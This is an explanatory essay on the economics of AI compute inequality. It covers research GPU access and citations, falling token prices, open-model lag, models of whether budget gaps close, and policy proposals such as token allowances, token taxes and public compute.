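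In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37 per cent of companies said that AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than before. This could mean that AI has stopped adding to profits, or that the same companies are pulling away, gaining more each year while the rest gain nothing. Profits can also stay flat because competition passes the benefit to customers. If every accounting firm halves the time an audit takes and cuts its price to match, the clients gain and no firm moves ahead of another.

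### Researchers and their chips

In AI research, the scarce resource is usually access to GPUs, the chips used to train and test models. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget to rent cloud computing. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks them, identified none from academia. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named unequal access to compute as a main driver of the divide in AI research.

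Academics still publish research on large, general-purpose models, even though universities have largely lost the ability to build the largest ones. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on these models at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academic institutions accounted for 4,851 papers and companies for 1,425. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but an average of 46, because a small number of projects, mostly run by companies, used very large clusters.

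In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) give the most careful answer to the separate question of whether more hardware brings more recognition. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and calculated the computing capability of the largest set of GPUs that each paper reported. They then compared this capability with citations and awards for papers from 2020 to 2023.

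| | Share belonging to the 20% of papers with the most computing capability |
|---|---|
| Computing capability | 84–90% |
| Citations | 27–32% |
| Paper awards | 20–33% |

If capability made no difference, these papers would have received about 20 per cent of the citations. They received somewhat more, but far less than in proportion to their hardware. After adjustment for year, venue and topic, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, enough to move a paper from the middle of its field to just above it. Of the papers with the most hardware, 14.5 per cent were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others.

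Both studies depend on what researchers disclose. Only 39 per cent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao, Huang and colleagues checked 140 papers against their authors' own accounts and found that 46 per cent had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments that were left out. Errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker. Neither study has a good record of projects that failed for lack of compute or never began. Hao, Huang and colleagues did compare accepted and rejected papers at one conference, and the rejected papers had used less hardware on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

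Adjusting for topic may also hide part of the advantage. A laboratory with a thousand GPUs can study how large models learn, while one with four may have to choose a different subject. If the first subject attracts more citations, compute has helped the richer laboratory, but a comparison within each topic won't show it. The position paper *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* argues that concentrated compute shapes which questions researchers ask, which results they can reproduce and who helps set research agendas. It doesn't measure these effects, and citation counts would be a poor way to do so because they leave out research that a lack of compute prevented.

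### Scientists who use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. For their paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), they used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers. The University of Chicago summarises the results in *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

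Those ratios are far larger than any in the studies of firms, but selection may explain much of them. Most of the difference in citations comes from the number of papers, since AI users receive only 1.6 times as many citations per paper as other scientists (4.85 divided by 3.02). And prolific scientists have more chances to be counted as users. Suppose that 5 per cent of all papers use AI, at random, and that one such paper makes its author a user. A scientist with three papers then has a 14 per cent chance of being counted as a user, and one with thirty has a 79 per cent chance, so AI users would appear much more productive even if AI had no effect.

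*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a preprint by Hao, Xu and colleagues, reports that AI users remained ahead in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers. This makes it less likely that they were ahead simply because they had been stronger scientists from the start. The comparison can't rule out that ambition, a well-funded laboratory or a fashionable subject led some of them both to AI and to success.

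The study also provides little evidence about unequal budgets for today's models. According to Physics World, it covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics and five other natural sciences. Much of the AI in it must therefore be older machine learning that a scientist could run on an ordinary computer. The study also compares using AI with not using it, rather than using more compute with using less.

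Its findings about science as a whole suggest that individual gains partly cancel out. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics scientists study and a 22 per cent reduction in their engagement with one another's work. If AI users concentrate on the same data-rich subjects, they may be competing for the same discoveries and attention, much like the developers with their new applications.

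### Has anyone observed the loop?

Merton's account of cumulative advantage suggests a loop in which compute helps researchers produce recognised work, and recognition brings the grants and positions that provide more compute. None of these studies follows the same people through the whole loop. Chen and colleagues measure the first half and find that hardware is weakly associated with citations and awards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* describes funding and infrastructure as two "potentially compounding barriers", but does not test whether they compound.

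Chen and colleagues already have some of the necessary data, with authors, citations and hardware for six years of papers. Somebody could use them to check whether researchers whose early papers did unexpectedly well went on to use more GPUs. But talent could produce the same pattern, for the reasons Gelastopoulos and colleagues gave. A regression discontinuity would be a stronger test. It would compare researchers who narrowly won an award of computing time with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners had more compute from other sources three years later, the award would be the likely cause.

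The first link, from compute to recognition, is weak, which limits how strong the loop can be, at least where recognition means citations within a topic. Ten times the compute is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points. For citations alone to sustain a tenfold gap between two otherwise similar researchers, that small rise would have to bring the better-equipped one ten times as much compute as the other.

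The same difficulty arises with firms. The heavy early spenders that Kharazian and colleagues studied later grew and kept spending, but a start-up with patient investors could do both without help from AI.

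## Will falling prices and cheaper models close the gap?

The price of AI has roughly halved since the spring of 2026. Ramp tracks the effective price per million tokens, which is what its business customers pay across their usual mix of input and output. That price peaked at $1.15 in March, then fell to $0.68 by early September and about $0.56 by late October. In November, Kharazian put the latest monthly fall at 21 per cent.

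Some of the decline comes from businesses choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September. In April, Ramp found that businesses paid $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for Haiku 4.5. At those prices, a shift of that size would lower the average price by only 7 per cent, so lower prices probably account for most of the decline. The cheapest models have had some of the largest price cuts. Rike and Buchanan report that Anthropic cut prices by 90 per cent when it announced Haiku 5.5 in October, to match OpenAI's inexpensive Luna.

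Falling token prices understate how much cheaper AI has become, because today's tokens come from better models. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In one example from the report, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science (repeated in Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

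Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that estimate by 0.49 log points, so it is uncertain.

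These estimates may differ so much partly because they describe different buyers. Roodman's describes somebody who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index appears to track the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu found that any one model's posted price fell by only about 10 per cent a year, so most of the saving comes from moving to newer models. In April, businesses still paid $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but only $1.42 for the far better GPT-5.5.

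### How a gap in budgets becomes a delay

A price cut leaves the ratio between two budgets unchanged. At March's price, a user with $20 a month could buy 17 million tokens and a user with $400 could buy 348 million. At October's price, they could buy 36 million and 714 million. Both get about twice as many tokens as before, but the user with $400 still gets twenty times as many as the user with $20. The price cut therefore doesn't help the user with the smaller budget in a contest where only relative compute counts.

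The price cut does shorten the time a lighter user must wait to afford what a heavier user can buy today. If the cost of a given performance falls 13-fold a year, what costs $400 today will cost $20 in about fourteen months. The wait in years is the logarithm of the budget ratio divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cost falls each year. The table below applies this formula to the twentyfold gap among Claude Enterprise users and to the 600-fold gap between Ramp's top 1 per cent of firms and its median firm.

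| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Delay with a twentyfold gap | Delay with a 600-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.3 to 1.9 years | 2.8 to 4 years |
| Zhu | about 2-fold | 4.1 years | 8.8 years |

This assumes that the heavier user spends the whole budget on getting the best possible result from a single task, which exaggerates the delay for anyone who spreads the money over many tasks. It also assumes that cost is the only obstacle, but lower prices won't give users access to a model that its developer restricts to approved organisations.

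Falling prices don't shorten the delay over time. By the time the lighter user can afford what $400 buys today, $400 will buy something better. If both budgets stay the same and costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the lighter user will be fourteen months behind in both 2027 and 2030. If only the heavier user's budget doubles, the delay grows by about three months. Cheaper AI can close the gap in results only if a fourteen-month delay comes to make less difference to them.

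### Why bills rise while prices fall

A bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. In Ramp's token data, use rose 37 per cent in the four weeks to late October, which more than offset the fall in price.

Some of the extra tokens are used on the same tasks as before, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Zhu found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. That is hard to reconcile with a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark question, unless buyers were mostly using newer reasoning models for tasks that a cheaper model could have done. Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more costly models, so a user who always wants the best model may save nothing.

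Cheaper tokens also make new uses worthwhile. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, compares this with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century argument that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. But Phillips points out that AI spending has slowed sharply while usage has surged, so price cuts have offset much of the growth in volume.

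Rising token use is harder on people with fixed budgets. Suppose the price of a token halves, but the usual way of doing a task now takes three times as many tokens. Each task then costs 50% more. A user limited to $20 a month can complete a third fewer tasks than before, unless she keeps using the older method. A firm that can raise its budget by half can still complete as many tasks as before, and presumably do them better.

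The heaviest spenders may be growing more frugal. Kharazian told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can get a lot of work done. If that continued, the spending gap would narrow. October's figures don't yet show this, since median spending rose by 9 per cent in the top 1 per cent of firms, while the median firm's spending rose by about 6 per cent.

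### Could compute become scarce?

Prices could also start rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold.

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The total was about 20 billion with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions can easily reach. The total falls because the chips have to keep fetching everything the model has processed so far. A token generated by an agent deep in a long task can therefore take up forty times as much capacity as one generated in a short chat.

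The demand figures are rougher. Reports suggested that some engineers at Apple could use up to $300 of tokens a day and that Meta's staff had used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could meet that demand five times over with short requests, but at the growth rates above, the surplus would disappear in about a year and a half. With the longest requests, they might already fall short. The tenfold growth rate comes from counts of tokens at Google and across all providers. These counts mix large and small models and include growth caused by falling prices.

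Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, the price of frontier access would rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller models. Everyday users might not notice much of a loss, because small models improve so quickly, but the gap between the models the two groups use would grow. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours, which affects subscribers with a fixed allowance more than customers who can pay per token.

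The supply of frontier agents looks tight even a year ahead. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million frontier agents at once, or nearly 2 billion agents running cheaper models. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users. If each of them wanted one frontier agent running all the time, even the highest estimate would leave four in five without one.

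Since May, however, token prices have fallen. Phillips reports that the price of renting AI chips has risen over the year, as it would in a shortage. Users haven't felt this increase because OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war and cheaper open models compete with both. Phillips argues that providing AI costs the industry more than it can charge, and that the difference is growing. If so, investors are paying part of every user's bill, and prices could rise once the investors stop. Before that happens, Kharazian expects stronger competition from SpaceXAI, which 6.3 per cent of Ramp's customers paid in October.

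### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit how much developers can charge for anything except the newest capabilities, because any company with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model and sell access to it. In late May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It scored 152, close to GPT-5's score from August 2025, so it was about nine months behind. Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, but cost $4 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's price.

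*Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites an October 2025 Epoch AI estimate that put the average lag at around three months. The two figures may not use the same method, so they don't establish that the lag has tripled. Rike and Buchanan reported in October that two newer open models, Mistral's Large 4 and the first flagship model from the American company Reflection AI, matched the leading Chinese ones. These models give users more choice but don't bring open models closer to the frontier.

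The lag can be much longer on particular kinds of work than an average over many benchmarks suggests. Small, cheap models did far worse on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games than on its short puzzles, so people who use a cheap model as an agent may be further behind than people who use one to answer questions.

Ramp found that only 6.4 per cent of the businesses that pay for AI use open models. Running one privately takes expensive equipment. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters and fills about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. Most people benefit from open models indirectly, through the lower prices that other companies have to charge.

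### Why a growing budget may buy a shrinking lead

A nine-month lag could mean a large or small difference in performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a July 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues that the difference will eventually become small, even if the richest developers keep increasing their budgets exponentially. "Meek" models are those built or run on a small, fixed budget.

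The argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text. Developers have found that loss falls with training compute C in a regular way:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The paper uses A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With this α, ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. Each tenfold increase therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before.

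Two kinds of progress help every developer. Chips do 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms make a given amount of computing go 2.8 times as far. A developer who spends the same amount every year thus has 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leading developers also spend 3.57 times as much money each year, so their effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

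A·C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

Both terms inside the brackets start at 1, so there is no gap at first. The second term shrinks faster, which opens a gap. But both are heading for zero, and once the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, the follower closes in. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when the gap is largest:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α·ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

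The table uses the paper's example of two developers who both begin with a $1,000 training budget.

| Years | Leader's budget, relative to follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 113 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

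By year ten the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower but has less than half the lead it had in year three. By year twenty its budget would be about $113 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, so it would have to stop increasing its spending well before then. If its budget stopped growing, both developers would improve at the same rate and the gap would still shrink.

When the gap peaks depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, it peaks after nine or ten years instead of three. Those years are counted from when the follower's budget was enough to build one of the best models, which for $1,000 was about 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the model predicts a peak in the early to middle 2020s.

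It is much less clear that a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of text at the gap's peak to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. In year twenty the observer would need about 220 tokens, which is still less than a page.

The formula also describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models heavily on problems with checkable answers and on text written by other models, which can teach them things no person has written down. *Meek Models* acknowledges that its argument may not hold for such training or for direct competition, where a better-resourced opponent can look for situations the weaker one has never encountered.

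### Users who run models instead of building them

Most people never train a model. *Meek Models* finds that the gap in the quality of models people can afford to run closes much sooner than the gap in training.

Suppose a user will pay a fixed amount per token. The paper's example is a cent per million tokens, a seventh of what businesses paid for GPT-5-nano in April. The paper assumes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which ranged up to 900-fold depending on the level of performance. The user can then run a model that is effectively nine times as large each year. Under the usual rule for training efficiently, that model needs 81 times as much training compute, because the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the model. Better training algorithms multiply that by another 2.8.

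The effective training compute behind the user's model thus grows about 227-fold a year, while the frontier's grows 14-fold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 16 each year. A user whose affordable model has a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute would catch up in about twenty months. The calculation slightly double-counts algorithmic progress, but even without the factor of 2.8, the gap would shrink nearly sixfold a year and the user would catch up in about two years and seven months.

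After that, the user can run the best model available, so the gap is zero. In practice, a user who pays a fixed price per token falls behind again whenever developers release a much larger model, and the paper's smooth growth rates leave out such jumps. They also leave out profit, although a developer with the only model of its kind can charge far more than the model costs to run.

The paper compares its prediction with a ranking of commercial models from mid-2025. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best model at any price. The gap between small and large models looked steady or growing, but those comparisons were inconclusive. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the leaders had less and less room to stay ahead.

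Most importantly, the calculation concerns the price of each token, and therefore the quality of the model. Even if the analyst with forty agents and the analyst with one both used the best model, the first would still have forty times as many agents.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 paper from the same MIT group, shows that two reasonable measures of the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions about whether cheap models catch up.

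A bounded measure has a ceiling, such as 100 per cent on a test. If performance never falls as compute grows, the gap between the leader and the follower on a bounded measure eventually vanishes, because both keep improving, neither can pass the ceiling, and so both approach the same limit. The proof doesn't depend on a particular formula for how compute improves performance, so it is much more general than the argument from loss.

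An unbounded measure has no ceiling, and there the gap vanishes only if performance P grows very slowly. The condition is that

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows without limit

The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially, but at different rates. If the leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a factor a, the logarithms of their compute grow like t·log b and t·log a. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so a performance measure that grows exactly like log log C leaves a constant gap. The gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than log log C and stays open if it grows faster. The result also requires that performance change smoothly with compute, and that its growth relative to log log C eventually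 either keep rising or keep falling.

In base-ten logarithms, log log C rises only from 1.30 to 1.60 when compute increases a hundred billion billion times, from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰. Most unbounded measures that people would pay to improve probably grow faster than that.

The paper illustrates the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check her agent's work every few hours and wants as many of the pieces she checks as possible to be right. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve her almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest project that an agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Projects can be any length, so he will always gain from a better model.

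The paper applies both measures to METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time people need to do it. It assumes that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and that since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, a developer with a fixed budget has followed the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Its formulas give these results:

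| | March 2025 | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 50% success, frontier | 1.1 hours | 37 hours | 14,300 hours |
| Longest task at 50% success, fixed budget | 22 minutes | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on a one-hour task, frontier | 51% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget | 29% | 69% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the frontier model's lead grows to more than 25 points and then shrinks to about 3. But when the same two models are compared by the longest task each can complete, the lead grows from threefold to fifteenfold to more than two hundredfold. The paper calls these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and those for distant dates depend on today's trends continuing unchanged.

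On a bounded measure, the relative gap can keep growing while the absolute gap shrinks. In the table of losses above, the follower's avoidable loss rises from 1.5 times the leader's after two years to about seven times after ten. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute (2^(1/0.155) ≈ 88). Going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy therefore takes the same proportional increase in compute as going from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, but the second gain is barely visible on a chart of test scores.

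A small improvement in a model can still make a large difference in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 37 per cent of such tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent. A difference of less than one point per step becomes more than 50 points over the whole task, which is why reliability can matter so much more for an agent than for a chatbot.

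The paper extends its results to inference compute, where the measures behave the same way. Success rates from repeated attempts have a ceiling, so differences in spending on a single task eventually stop mattering. Some measures without a theoretical ceiling, including the length of task an agent can finish, also show sharply diminishing returns to extra tokens in practice. But the paper leaves open what happens when someone uses a growing budget to do more tasks, as the analyst with forty agents does.

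### Pay and competition

The paper has no data on wages, so any conclusion about them needs further assumptions about what employers and clients pay for. If clients pay a fixed fee for each correct tax return, and a cheap model and an expensive one both get 99 per cent of returns right, accountants with bigger budgets would earn almost no more per return than those with smaller ones, and their incomes would converge. Their incomes might also fall, because clients have little reason to pay a high fee if anyone with a cheap model can prepare a correct return.

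If pay rises with the size of the project instead, a gap in models can last. A developer whose agent can finish a week's work at a time can bid for contracts that another developer has to turn down. But the advantage doesn't compound just because task length has no upper limit. In the paper's example, effective compute at the frontier grows about 11-fold a year and the length of task an agent can complete grows 3.3-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5. If earnings rose in proportion to task length, ten times the effective compute would bring in only about three times the money. The lead persists because someone keeps paying for more effective compute, and with an elasticity below 1 the extra earnings wouldn't be enough to cover it.

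In a competition, the value of extra compute depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world's best human chess players, so a supercomputer is an advantage only against other computers. The paper measures playing strength in a way that works like spending in the contest formula when r is 1. Strength can rise without limit, but the chance of beating a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. For users of AI, passing a professional exam or meeting a building code resembles playing a fixed opponent, while a lawsuit against a firm that keeps upgrading its own agents resembles playing one that keeps improving.

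In contests with one winner, the quality of the work can converge while the rewards don't. If a government always gives a contract to the highest-scoring bid, a lead of a hundredth of a point is as good as a lead of ten points. A small lead is worth less when the judge is imprecise. Suppose a client's opinion of each bid varies randomly around its true quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A bid that is 10 points better then wins 92 per cent of the time, and a bid that is 1 point better wins 56 per cent. Better cheap models would help the weaker bidder with such a client, but not if a precise automated test picks the winner and her bid still scores lower.

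### When months matter

The gap may close too late for people who are building a career or a company now. In the *Meek Models* calculation, the gap in loss takes about three years to peak and another six to halve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges that any gap that ends at zero has to rise before it falls, and that the wait may be long.

Secrecy could make the gap last longer. Both papers assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but leading developers keep some of their methods to themselves. If algorithmic progress were worth only 1.4-fold a year to the developer with the fixed budget, instead of 2.8-fold, the gap would peak after four and a half years and be twice as large. It would still close eventually, as long as some progress reached everyone.

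Where models are improving quickly, the delay can greatly increase the chip time a user needs. At the rate TasteVal measured for AI research, someone nine months behind, as users of the best open model were in May, would need eight times as much chip time to reach the same score.

Catching up also doesn't undo what the other user gained in the meantime. If better agents won one analyst extra clients while her rival was waiting for cheap models, those clients may stay with her even after both have the same tools. Her lead would then fade if she kept only part of it each year, but keep growing if having more clients helped her win still more.

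## Would subsidised or guaranteed access close the gap?

Governments could give people more access to AI now instead of waiting for cheaper models. Wheeler warns that falling prices alone won't close the "token divide". Proposals for closing it differ on whether lighter users are held back by a lack of money, permission or skill.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it provides | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
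| Token floor | AI developers, through a levy, or an existing broadband fund | A monthly allowance for everyone | Price, up to the allowance |
| Non-discrimination rule | Nobody directly | Equal terms for firms that build on AI models | Permission |
| Token tax | Developers and their customers | Public revenue | Price, upwards |
| Public compute | Taxpayers | Chips or tokens for chosen researchers | Price, for those chosen |
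| Subscription with a course | Taxpayers | A year's paid plan and some teaching | Price and perhaps skill |

### A floor of tokens

Frazier wants Congress to create an AI Access Fund and the Treasury to buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. Every American would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model, so a restaurant owner in Texas could use hers for legal help one month and business planning the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "Universal Basic Compute", which would give every citizen a share of a future GPT model. Frazier prefers the fund because Altman's plan would leave one company in control.

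An allocation counted in tokens would be awkward to run. Claude Opus costs much more per token than Claude Haiku, so if one token of allowance bought one token of either, everybody would have a reason to choose Opus. The Treasury would have to deduct more allowance per token for more expensive models, which would in effect make the allowance a sum of money.

Frazier doesn't propose an amount, but $20 a month, the price of a basic subscription, is a reasonable amount to test. For comparison, Fortune (2026) relays a report that Uber limited AI spending to $1,500 a month per employee after using up its annual AI budget in four months.

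| Monthly budget | Tokens at October's average price ($0.56 per million) | Multiple of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 allowance | 36 million | 1 |
| $1,500 (Uber's limit) | 2.7 billion | 75 |
| $10,200 (Ramp's top 1 per cent of firms) | 18 billion | 510 |

The choice of provider matters too. At the prices Fortune reported in September, $20 would buy 42 million tokens from OpenAI or 22 million from Anthropic.

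An allowance of 36 million tokens is a lot for somebody on a free plan. The analyst with no budget had forty companies to compare, each with about 20,000 tokens of documents. An agent that reread all of a company's documents at each of thirty steps would use 600,000 tokens. Forty such agents would use 24 million, costing about $13. She could do the job once a month, though checking the results would still take her time. The allowance would cover much less of the work on harder problems. One $300 attempt at an open Erdős problem would use fifteen months' allowance.

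The allowance would help her much less in a contest. Suppose she already spends $20 and her rival $1,500, and both receive the allowance. The ratio of her rival's budget to hers falls from 75 to 38. Her chance of winning rises from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent if r, the exponent in the contest formula, is 1, and from 21 to 25 per cent if r is 0.3.

A floor could weaken the feedback between earnings and compute, but only if returns are unusually high. In the earlier model with β = 1.1, budgets that started above $1,000 grew and those that started below it shrank. Adding $20 every period lowers that threshold to about $770. A budget that starts at $500 still shrinks, but it settles at about $96 instead of falling towards zero. With β below 1, users who reinvest catch up anyway, and the floor mostly helps them do so sooner.

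### Paying for it

Giving each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $20 a month would cost about $65 billion a year. Application developers paid just over $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, according to an estimate cited by Ramzanali and Wheeler. A 10 per cent levy on those payments would have financed $1.14 a month per adult, or two million tokens. The levy would raise more if it also covered subscriptions, and revenue has grown since 2025, but financing $20 for everyone would still require a very large levy.

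Targeting would cost far less. More than 23 million households relied on the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal broadband subsidy, before its funding expired in 2024, according to official data quoted in Kajeet's *AI Requires Access* (2026). Giving each of those households $20 a month would cost $5.5 billion a year. As with that programme, "guaranteed" access would end if the funding ran out.

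Frazier also suggests using money from the Universal Service Fund, which helps pay for internet connections. The Supreme Court has upheld the fund, but WHYY's *No internet, no screen time?* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is considering changes to E-Rate, the part that supports schools and libraries. Moving money from connections to tokens could also hurt the people with the least access, since people without broadband can't use many tokens.

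A tax on tokens could raise revenue from AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritise studying such taxes, mainly because governments may lose income tax if AI replaces workers. Developers would owe a percentage of their token sales, such as 10 per cent, to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI developers would benefit.

The tax could widen the gap among users. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that if developers pass on the cost, people who can barely afford AI may have to give it up. If a 10 per cent tax were passed on in full, $20 would buy 9 per cent fewer tokens. They would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. Under the usual meaning of those terms, a student would pay the tax on her subscription but a trading firm would be exempt on its coding agents.

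A tax that covered business use and paid for equal allowances would have the opposite effect. At 10 per cent, a user who spent $1,500 would pay $150 and one who spent $20 would pay $2. Firms could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own hardware, a problem that Irwin and colleagues consider unsolved. To address the concern that the tax would discourage innovation, they suggest exempting smaller companies and phasing it in once AI profits become very large. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment instead argued for funding the response to AI through corporate income taxes.

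### Rules against discrimination

Subsidies can't help a user whom a developer refuses to serve. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose barring model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, as American law once did for railroads and telephone companies. Under their rules, a provider couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it, as they believe Anthropic did to Windsurf, or use customers' data to copy their products. American states or Congress could pass such rules. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

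The rule would protect firms that build on models and, indirectly, the people who use their products. It would not reduce differences in budgets. Volume discounts would presumably remain legal, as would a fast mode at six times the normal price if anyone could buy it. Much would also depend on how regulators interpreted "unjust". Anthropic could argue that it restricts Mythos for safety reasons, and a regulator might agree.

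The proposal therefore addresses one possible source of feedback, in which a provider favours its own applications and gains customers and data as a result. It could most help a young company that depends on one model, but would do very little for an employee with a small token budget.

### Public compute for researchers

Frazier argued at a panel that only people with tokens and GPUs can do the research needed to hold AI laboratories accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). With public compute, taxpayers would pay for those resources and a public body would allocate them to researchers.

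Hardware is only weakly linked to citations, so subsidised or guaranteed access probably wouldn't transform many academic careers. The argument for giving independent evaluators such access is stronger. Scores on hard tasks can keep rising with larger token budgets, so an outside evaluator with too small a budget could badly underestimate what a model can do. Even with enough compute, the evaluator would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

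An agency could reinforce an existing gap through the way it allocates compute. If it favours researchers with strong records, past access to compute will help determine future access, unless the agency deliberately spreads its awards widely.

### What access programmes have shown

Malta has gone furthest in giving ordinary people a paid AI plan. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) announced a free online course for residents aged 14 and over. The course takes about two hours, according to Smith's *Malta launches national AI literacy programme in partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI*. People who finish it get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the AI assistant Copilot. OpenAI (2026) presented the scheme as a way to bring ChatGPT Plus to all citizens.

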